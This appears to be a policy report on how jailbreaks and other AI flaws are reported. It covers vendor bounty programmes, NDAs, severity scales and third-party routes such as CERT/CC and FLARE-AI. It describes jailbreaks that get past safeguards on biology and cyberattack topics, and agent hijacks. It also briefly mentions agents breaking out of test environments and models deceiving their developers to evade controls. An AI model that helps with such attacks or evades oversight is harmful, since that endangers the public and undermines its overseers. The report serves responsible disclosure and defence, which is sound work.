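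Stenberg hoped that ending payments would remove the incentive to send made-up reports. But HackerOne's figures already suggested that money was not the only cause. Ruby, Node and Rails also ran paid programmes, and their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year.

After curl stopped paying, the number of reports fell only briefly. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that were real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%. If both figures are right, curl was receiving at least six times as many real vulnerabilities per month as in 2025, without paying for any of them. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring. He added that AI had helped with all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months, and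 that most were accurate but far too long.

Ending payment probably contributed little to this improvement. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that the main cause was better tools, and that countless other projects had seen the same change. Daniel's argument may also explain why people kept reporting for free. If a few prompts are enough to find a bug, the finder needs less compensation.

Curl's maintainers couldn't ignore the accurate reports, because real bugs need fixes. In one October week, they received about ten new reports a day, as Stenberg (2026) writes in his newsletter *Daniel's week*. From 26 October, they asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where others can help, and kept only the serious ones private. Over 90% of recent submissions had not been serious enough to stay private under this rule.

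### Google and Apple

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

This seems to contradict Stenberg, who says that false reports to curl have nearly disappeared. One possible reason is that Google was still paying, so people had more to gain from sending unchecked reports. But the two organisations run different software and may attract different reporters, so comparing them can't show whether payment explains the difference. Google also gave no figures.

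Google still offers bounties despite the pause. It directs people to its other programmes and promises an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google expected to pay out more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million of 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, even though it had cut some individual rewards. It now prefers short reports with proof that the bug exists.

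Apple instead capped how many reports each researcher may submit and imposed a 30-day wait, though researchers can ask for a higher quota, according to The Decoder, which cites the *Financial Times*. Bynario hit the cap when trying to report a macOS flaw, and Apple contacted the company later. Unless Apple raises the quota in time, the cap restricts a careful researcher with several real findings much as it restricts someone who submits unchecked chatbot output.

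### What this means for unpaid AI channels

All three cases concern conventional software bugs that people found or described with AI, so they don't show what arrives in a safety mailbox. But they give vendors a reason to be careful with an open jailbreak bounty, because people could use a model to generate thousands of jailbreak attempts as easily as they generate bug reports.

Curl's experience suggests that refusing to pay won't keep the number of reports down for long. It also doesn't show that an unpaid AI channel will get reports as good as curl's. Someone who reports a real vulnerability to curl still gets a severity assessment and a CVE number, and can eventually discuss it in public. Someone who emails an AI vendor's safety mailbox may get none of these, so if the vendor receives poor reports or very few, the lack of payment may be only part of the reason.

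Vendors can filter reports without paying or ignoring reporters. Nextcloud accepts AI-assisted reports only if the reporter has checked them by hand and can prove it with screenshots. A vendor could ask for similar proof of a jailbreak, such as full transcripts, and test the attack automatically before anyone reads the report. Stenberg considered charging a submission fee, but decided that international payments would be a nuisance and that it would deter some people with real findings.

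Large AI companies should also be able to handle more reports than curl. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that open-source projects are especially exposed because they have small teams and little help with the initial sorting of reports. HackerOne sells that help, so it has an interest in saying this, but large AI companies do have more staff.

Vendors have to spend more on replies and rewards as reports multiply, but safe harbour and a publication rule add little to the expense because a vendor can write them once for everyone. OpenAI has already done this for safe harbour, and could add a sentence on whether its 90-day target applies to reports sent through the model behaviour form.

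## Bounty programmes that accept some of the excluded problems

OpenAI and Anthropic have opened formal programmes for some of the model problems that their security bounties exclude. Each programme accepts only a few kinds of problem, and the two that pay for jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement.

| Programme | Accepts | Leaves out | Who may enter | Pay | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
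| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, ways round account controls | Jailbreaks | The public | Up to $7,500 at launch | No NDA announced |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Other subjects | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Narrow jailbreaks, other subjects | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA |
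| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | Other subjects | Anyone | None | No NDA, but researchers agree the timing before publishing |

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

Much of this programme, which OpenAI launched in March 2026, concerns agents. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacks that work at least half the time and of an agent performing a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions if the researcher can point to plausible and material harm. Researchers may test risks from MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools and data) if they obey the terms of any third party involved.

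OpenAI also accepts reports of model answers that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and of ways to get around its account controls, such as defeating checks for automated use or evading a ban. Fixing these problems protects OpenAI's business at least as much as it protects its users.

It is slightly unclear whether OpenAI excludes every jailbreak. Its examples of excluded jailbreaks are trivial ones that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. It also offers to consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. A jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon is far from trivial, but most of the people it endangers are not users, and OpenAI has long said that such problems have no discrete fix. OpenAI would probably reject a report of one.

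The pay is modest, with a top reward of $7,500 when the security bounty went up to $100,000, according to Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit. OpenAI has since raised its security rewards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), it more than quadrupled the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings, on average, in November, so the older usual range of $200 to $6,500 is out of date. An exceptional finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses.

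That increase applied to the security programme. If the safety maximum is still $7,500, the top security reward is about 23 times the top safety reward. Some difference is reasonable, since a critical security flaw can expose every customer's data. But a reliable agent hijack planted on a popular web page could also affect many people.

### Paying for biology jailbreaks

Anthropic began paying for universal jailbreaks before OpenAI did. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for new ones in high-risk areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave participants access to unreleased safeguards. It ran a similar round in 2025 to test its Constitutional Classifiers, automated systems that guard a model against jailbreaks. That year the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers and listed Anthropic's as the only bounty for universal jailbreaks, with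 a maximum of $25,000.

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT's agent. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. It repeated the offer for GPT-5 that September, but also required the prompt to work without triggering moderation. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI reduced the test to five biology questions and made any reward for partial success discretionary.

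In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these rounds into a continuous private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 remained in scope until 27 July, when GPT-5.6 replaced it. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA.

The continuous schedule is an improvement. Applications for the GPT-5 round closed after three weeks, so a researcher who found a jailbreak in October 2025 would have been too late to apply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such programmes should run all year, and OpenAI's now does, though only for biology.

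Under the April terms, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed. Anyone who succeeded later could get a smaller discretionary award or nothing, and the NDA would still cover their work. Anthropic instead offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. It sets the amount with an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, so researchers can't work out beforehand how much a finding will earn.

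Anthropic gives the people it accepts its list of harmful biology questions and free access to a version of its most advanced model with the current safeguards. The access may matter nearly as much as the money, because Anthropic has authorised the dangerous questions in advance.

Anthropic's first offer included chemical and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's 2025 rounds included chemistry, but the current terms of both programmes name only biology. A chemical weapon finding like the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI would qualify on Claude or ChatGPT only if the method also worked on the biology questions.

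Reports of other Claude jailbreaks go to the safety mailbox named in Anthropic's disclosure policy. As of May 2026, Anthropic's public HackerOne page listed a different address, modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, so it may be sensible to write to both.

### The US government's action over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's cyber programme grew out of a dispute with the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it.

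According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past the safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended the model for everyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the government shut down access, which is slightly too simple, though the order left Anthropic little choice. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

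The severity of the jailbreak remained in dispute. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), appeared while the model was still offline. It reports that Anthropic called the problem potentially narrow and said the evidence was only verbal, while the administration relied on a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, which Anthropic's own timeline omits.

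Anthropic later tested the reported technique on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It concluded that the technique had only made Fable 5 do routine defensive work, which the model's safeguards normally block because they are designed to err on the side of refusing requests, including many that are probably harmless.

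Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the conclusion has some outside support. Anthropic showed the White House's report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who said she was not being paid for her opinion. According to an analysis quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the affair on his blog, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so a vendor can't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

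Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary coding and debugging. A report of a fairly minor jailbreak can therefore lead to a fix that annoys many users, which gives vendors a reason to measure severity before they react.

### An open programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic announced the new programme in the same post as the end of the export controls, so the link between them is well supported. Researchers submit findings through HackerOne and, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, may also report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors.

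A jailbreak does not have to be universal to be worth submitting, so the programme can accept a narrow finding like Amazon's. It is much less certain that the programme would have prevented the June crisis, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners and had little need for a public form to reach the company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the cyber programme is more open than the biology one because Anthropic was under more pressure, and that the severity of the risk had little to do with it. The timing is consistent with this, but differences between the two subjects could also justify different rules. In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic treats much security work as useful to both attackers and defenders, and a description of a cyber jailbreak may help defenders fix something. Far fewer people have a legitimate reason to read detailed answers about biological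 weapons.

Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its key jailbreak submission channels around the clock. It did not say whether these include the safety mailboxes.

### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Without a common scale, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to settle how bad the Fable 5 jailbreak was. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which Anthropic has published as an early draft, is meant to supply one. Its scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four things:

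- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the finding is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

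Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could, it would have been serious at the time. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The step resembles Google's clause on harmful answers that are already available online, but it uses a scale instead of a yes-or-no test.

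The Amazon finding would presumably also score zero, and so count as informational, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, even though the jailbreak took a major model offline for nearly three weeks. The government may have overreacted. It may also have cared about something the scale leaves out, such as how well the safeguards would hold against a better attack.

A technique gets the maximum score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This fairly reflects the immediate danger, but a vendor that fixes the highest-scoring problems first may make a discreet researcher wait longer than someone who posted a jailbreak on social media. The assessor could correct this by using the power to raise a score.

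CNAS proposes four measures that overlap heavily with Anthropic's but add "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single reply or also over a long conversation or an agent's extended task. CNAS and Anthropic disagree more about who should do the scoring. CNAS wants the National Security Agency and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run a process for reproducing each jailbreak and assessing its risk.

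Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to developers grading attacks on their own safeguards, because a company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to understate an attack's success. A published scale helps somewhat, since an outside expert can check the result. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the rubrics for their biology bounties private, so outside experts can't check those results in the same way.

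### What the NDAs forbid

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need express permission to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The test questions, safeguard design, models under test and other participants' names are also confidential.

Anthropic, by contrast, may store, share or publish anything submitted to the programme, indefinitely and without further obligation to the participant. It could therefore publish a paper about a jailbreak that its finder isn't allowed to discuss.

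OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. A participant who thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected a submission therefore can't show the correspondence to an outside expert. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found this complaint among commenters on Hacker News, who also objected that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report. Forum commenters don't represent all researchers, but at least one said the subject was within their interests and that an NDA was a lot to ask.

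### How much secrecy does dangerous content need?

Some secrecy is justified because anyone who learns the method can use it until the vendor has a fix. The test questions are also sensitive, because they show which knowledge the vendor considers most dangerous and because people who had seen them could train or prompt a system to pass the test.

Long confidentiality is also easier to justify for biological findings than for ordinary software bugs, whose details are mostly harmless once everyone has installed the patch. Accurate instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are still dangerous after the vendor has blocked the jailbreak that produced them, and the same jailbreak may still work on another company's model.

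These reasons support keeping harmful outputs secret permanently and full prompts secret for a long time, but they don't justify permanently barring researchers from saying that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the vendor took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division, with an NDA that would cover harmful outputs and complete prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period.

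Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an end date in its published terms. But Anthropic does set deadlines for publishing flaws it finds in other companies' software. From January 2027, it will publish serious vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and other bugs after 45 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic's reason is that when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

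The same reasoning probably applies to some jailbreaks. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. If one skilled team can find a weakness that quickly, an NDA can't keep it from every other skilled team for years. Other jailbreaks may be harder to find. In January, Anthropic had reported that more than 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak of its latest defences. A jailbreak that took that long to find would be worth keeping secret for longer.

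Under its software policy, Anthropic will also extend the deadline by agreement with the vendor when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or is difficult to fix. A jailbreak NDA could similarly set a date when the restriction on general discussion ends unless the vendor gives a specific reason to extend it.

### Telling the other affected companies

A universal jailbreak often works on models from several developers, and the first developer to hear of it may not be the one most at risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the NDAs let a participant warn the others. Anthropic's wording seems to rule this out without consent, since it covers disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme. It is less clear whether the restriction covers a method that the researcher discovered before joining or tested separately on another company's product.

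Someone who has joined both biology bounties and finds a single method that defeats both companies' safeguards might need OpenAI's permission to tell Anthropic about it, and Anthropic's permission to tell OpenAI.

The companies can share findings directly under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which may solve the problem in some cases. However, the researcher cannot check whether they have done so, and a developer outside the forum may not be told.

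Anthropic doesn't impose this restriction on people who report security bugs or cyber jailbreaks. An exception for other affected vendors would let dangerous details reach only companies that need them to fix the problem. Of the changes Barton-Cooper and Gleave want in the NDAs, this exception is probably the easiest to defend on safety grounds.

### Where to take a serious jailbreak

A researcher might find a universal jailbreak that gets accurate answers about biological weapons from several companies' models. They could report it through each vendor's unpaid channel, apply to a paid programme, or publish.

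Researchers can use the unpaid channels immediately. They can write to every affected company on the same day without signing anything, and can still discuss the finding later. But judging by the record so far, they may receive only an automatic reply, and their legal protection varies by vendor.

A paid programme gives researchers a much better chance of having someone qualified assess their finding, and possibly $35,000 or $50,000. They first have to be admitted, and they have to accept the NDA before they know whether the company will pay. Moussouris, who has long criticised NDAs in bug bounties, asks why anyone would sign one for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it. Signing is a fairly easy decision for a researcher who mainly wants the money or a quick fix, but a harder one for an academic who needs to publish or anyone who wants to warn other vendors. Before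 signing, they should ask the company in writing what they may do with a method they already have.

Publishing the full method immediately is the worst of these choices for public safety, because criminals could use it before any vendor reacts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X anyway. A public post may at least force a vendor to act. A researcher who hasn't signed an NDA can also announce that a serious jailbreak exists and describe how the vendors responded, without revealing the prompts.

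A recent complaint about Anthropic shows why that freedom can be useful. According to the summary in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher working with the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon reported two jailbreaks of Claude, and Anthropic marked them as resolved. The researcher later found that one of them still worked with exactly the same prompts, and got no answer from Anthropic. This is a second-hand account of one person's experience, so it is weak evidence of how often Anthropic's fixes fail. But a participant in the biology bounty who made the same discovery would need Anthropic's consent to mention it, because the NDA covers resolved jailbreaks.

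People can also earn money for finding jailbreaks through contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI developers. A prize doesn't by itself commit any developer to a fix, so someone with a dangerous finding would still want to tell the vendor.

If the jailbreak gets Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, the decision is much easier, because a researcher who uses Anthropic's open programme gives up little except the payment.

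## Reporting through someone other than the vendor

A researcher can take a finding to a third party if the vendor doesn't answer or the finding is out of scope. CERT/CC is usually the best choice for a serious jailbreak, because it contacts the affected vendors and no single vendor can suppress a finding there indefinitely. Most other third parties either collect reports for study or accept only problems that have already caused harm. None of them, including CERT/CC, can order a vendor to fix a jailbreak.

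| Route | What it accepts | Contacts the vendor? | Makes reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes, if its experts think the report warrants it | Yes |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any AI system | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents, mainly attacks on AI systems | Shares reports, but not necessarily with the vendor | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any AI system | No | Yes |
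| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Mainly incidents already in the news | No | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | Shares reports, but not necessarily with the vendor | No |
| California's reporting portal | "Critical safety incidents" | Not required to | No |

All rows except California's come from the survey Longpre and colleagues did for FLARE-AI, their tool for reporting AI flaws. They looked at these forms between July and September 2025, so some details may have changed.

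### CERT/CC

CERT/CC has helped researchers and software vendors coordinate fixes since 1988. It lets reporters stay anonymous, which only three of the twelve systems in the survey allow. AI researchers are less likely than software security experts to know about it.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review reports that arrive through FLARE-AI and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. CERT/CC can therefore decline a report. It can also issue CVE numbers and publish vulnerability notes. A jailbreak is more likely to get a note, as Kuszmar's did, than a CVE number.

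CERT/CC influences vendors mostly by publishing. It published its note on Kuszmar's jailbreak 45 days after notifying OpenAI, and a vendor that knows a note is coming has a reason to act first. But CERT/CC can't ensure that a fix works, and Kuszmar's method still worked on the morning the note came out.

### Databases and Mozilla's 0DIN

The public databases are meant to help people learn from AI failures. AVID accepts cases from anyone and sorts them under security, ethics and performance, so it covers both jailbreaks and biased answers. AIID mainly collects incidents that the news media have covered, so it is poorly suited to a jailbreak that nobody has used yet. MITRE ATLAS, which the MITRE Corporation maintains, documents how attackers target AI systems and how to defend against them. Its form is the longest in the survey, with 53 fields, 15 of them required.

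AVID is a public database with no process for warning the vendor, so submitting the full method of an unfixed jailbreak could amount to publishing it. It makes more sense to submit after a fix, when the entry can help other developers look for the same weakness.

0DIN is closer to CERT/CC. It is a bug bounty and coordinated disclosure platform for AI that puts the finder in touch with the affected vendors. It is the only route in the table that runs a bounty, so a researcher who wants payment for a jailbreak that the vendor excludes might try it first. It has no more power over the vendor than the databases do.

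### Can the public report to California?

Members of the public can report critical AI safety incidents to the state of California, but not ordinary jailbreaks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) required the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a way for developers and the public to report these incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* confirms that the portal is open and accepts confidential reports. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

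The difficulty is in showing that an incident qualifies. The law recognises four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

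The second is the closest to a weapons jailbreak. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A chemical weapon finding like the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI would qualify only after someone had used it to do harm. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and an outsider usually can't check whether a model passes that threshold.

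The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public, so even a qualifying public report may go unread. The office can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, but it doesn't have to reply to the sender or tell the developer.

The law requires developers to report their own critical incidents within 15 days, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if they don't comply. It also requires them to publish, with each new frontier model, a way for people to contact them. This is close to a legal right to a reporting channel, but a vendor could presumably comply without answering any of the messages it receives.

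California may widen the scheme. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked for ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which would expand incident reporting and let the state order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. They are not yet law, and a loss-of-control category wouldn't obviously include a model that complies when a user asks a forbidden question.

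### Federal agencies and the June 2026 bill

CISA's form is for organisations reporting cybersecurity incidents, especially ones that affect government or critical infrastructure, so someone who has found a jailbreak in their own session has no incident to report. The form has 18 to 20 required fields.

In June 2026 three members of the House of Representatives, Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer, announced a bill that would create a more suitable federal route. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary programme for reporting, collecting and tracking AI flaws, with a national database. NIST would also bring companies, researchers and agencies together to agree on definitions, ways to rank severity, and norms for when to publish a flaw.

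The bill defines a flaw in nearly the same words as the FLARE-AI paper, but adds that a flaw doesn't depend on malicious intent or actual harm. It also directs NIST to classify safety flaws as well as security ones. Jailbreaks and many false or harmful answers would therefore easily qualify as flaws.

It is less clear who could report one. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, describes a programme through which AI developers can disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The bill's text doesn't limit reporting to developers, but its list of who might share information includes industry, universities, nonprofits and public bodies, not independent individuals. The bill doesn't require vendors to report, reply or fix anything.

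The House Science Committee approved the bill over the summer. It had not reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), though Representative Jay Obernolte said the AI bills could be combined for a vote in December.

NIST may also struggle to handle reports of AI flaws. It already runs the National Vulnerability Database for conventional bugs, and ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’* reports that in April it stopped analysing every CVE entry and began concentrating on the most severe. AI flaw reports would probably need more analysis per entry, because many would be near-duplicates or hard to reproduce.

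### FLARE-AI

A finder who uses several of these routes has to fill in a separate form for each. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI is meant to replace these forms with a single report.

To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. (One of the twelve systems, an OECD framework, has no public form; some governments use it internally.) Security researchers also tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had previously found.

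The survey identified five design problems:

- Researchers can't easily find the right form, or tell whether they may stay anonymous or publish.
- Systems accept different kinds of problem and use incompatible lists of flaws and harms.
- Forms ask for very different amounts of information, from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to MITRE's 53, and often omit details needed for triage.
- Recipients share too little. Eight of the twelve systems have a process for coordinating with others, but the team found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors.
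- Forms give almost no guidance on material that is illegal to possess. Only AIID's covers child sexual abuse material.

The consultation also showed that people who report flaws want a short form, while people who receive reports want enough detail to act. No form can fully satisfy both, so FLARE-AI compromises by requiring six fields and offering up to 30, showing only those that fit the case.

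The form asks three yes-or-no questions. One asks about child sexual abuse material, and a "yes" stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers to these two sort reports into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. A jailbreak that nobody is known to have used would be a vulnerability. A chatbot's tendency to recommend the wrong dose of a medicine would be a hazard if it hadn't yet hurt anyone, since no attacker is involved.

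The reporter then describes the affected system and the flaw. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. It also suggests recipients, such as the developer of any model the reporter named. The reporter decides who receives the file, and can also download it and send it themselves.

When the team released the tool on 1 July 2026, it automatically delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu and colleagues, who called it a demo. For everyone else, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. CERT/CC is evidently one of the connected organisations, since Carnegie Mellon University says its engineers linked FLARE-AI to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. A reporter who selects OpenAI or Google should not assume that the report has arrived until someone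 there confirms it.

FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports for particular regulators, so it can't replace California's portal. Its developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They tested the form with security researchers and corrected the parts that people found confusing, but those tests couldn't show what vendors do with the reports.

### One jailbreak, four forms

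Suppose a researcher finds a single jailbreak that works on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and decides to tell all three developers and CERT/CC. These are the required fields on the forms in the survey:

| Form | Required fields | Would it accept a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vulnerability form on HackerOne | 5 | No; Anthropic uses a safety mailbox |
| Google's AI bounty form | 8–9 | No; Google uses in-product feedback |
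| OpenAI's Report Content | 6–9 | Possibly, though OpenAI directs jailbreaks to another form |
| CERT/CC | 13 | Possibly; it accepted Kuszmar's |
| Total | 32–36 | |

FLARE-AI requires six fields. This saves work, since much of the information on the four forms is the same, but a little less than the comparison suggests. Six fields are the minimum, and a report of a serious jailbreak should include many of the optional ones. Without the tool, the researcher could also write one good description and paste it into every form.

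The larger problem, shown in the last column, is that Anthropic and Google would probably reject the report, so the researcher would have filled in 13 or 14 of those fields for nothing. Anthropic makes an exception for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, but a vendor that excludes jailbreaks can still reject a FLARE-AI report about one.

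A researcher who knows the vendors' rules would use only CERT/CC's form out of these four. They would email Anthropic's safety mailbox, use OpenAI's model behaviour form, try Google's "Report a problem" panel, and file the full report with CERT/CC, naming all three companies. This takes less typing, and if CERT/CC takes the case, it can contact the vendors again on the researcher's behalf. Anyone who has signed an NDA for one of the biology bounties should get permission first.

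### Products built on someone else's model

A finder may not know which companies to name. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives instructions for making a bomb. The fault might lie in the airline's own settings or in the underlying model, in which case dozens of other products could have it too. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at Carnegie Mellon who advised the FLARE-AI team, says that a person who spots a problem in one system isn't checking whether other vendors have the same weakness.

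The finder could try the same prompt on the leading chatbots, but the result would be hard to interpret. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, so success on Claude wouldn't show that the airline uses Claude. If the prompt fails on all of them, the airline may have weakened a safeguard or may be using an older version of a model that its developer has since improved.

The airline is usually the right place to start, because it knows which model it bought and can switch off its chatbot immediately. But it may have no channel for AI problems, or may refer the finder to the model's developer. The developer would want to know which product the finder was using. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which people can also use inside the coding tool Cursor.

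FLARE-AI helps only partly. It can add a developer to the recipients when the reporter names the model, but this finder can't name it. Its creators list flaws that spread from one company's AI to another's products as future work. CERT/CC is better placed, because its staff can ask the airline which model it uses and then warn the developer and other customers. This is probably the strongest reason to involve a coordinator even when the first vendor answers promptly.

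### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to handle jailbreaks. Researchers could submit findings at any time of year, after proving their identity. Staff would grade each jailbreak on a published scale, and outside specialists would check whether dangerous answers were correct. The clearinghouse would then tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a deadline for a fix. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish, and pay a bounty with money from the participating developers. It would also publish statistics on how often people jailbreak each model and how long its developer takes to respond.

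CERT/CC already does some of this. The main additions are the grading, the money, the statistics and a store of jailbreak data that developers could use to train their filters. The grading would be particularly useful because developers now judge attacks on their own safeguards. The statistics would provide evidence of how vendors respond, which is almost entirely missing today.

(This proposal is separate from the federal clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026. As Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains, the federal one is for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, under the coordination of the Treasury Department. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government had oversold even that.)

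Funding is the first difficulty. Developers would pay for the bounties, but specialists in chemistry and biology are expensive too, and an organisation that depends on developers for money may hesitate to publish statistics that embarrass them. Government funding has its own risks. In 2025 the government-funded CVE programme, on which the whole software industry relies, went through what DiMolfetta (2026) calls a contracting fiasco (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). A mix of public money and fixed, multi-year fees from developers would be safer than either alone.

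The clearinghouse would also need vendors' cooperation for some of its work. It could receive a jailbreak, grade it, notify the vendor and publish a general warning without anyone's consent, much as CERT/CC does. But vendors would have to agree to provide bounty money, share data about fixes and promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts. A vendor that stayed out would still get the reports but could ignore them, and without legal deadlines for fixes, the clearinghouse would have to rely mainly on publicity to put pressure on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope that liability and regulation will push companies to take part, and that the clearinghouse could eventually provide a basis for such deadlines.

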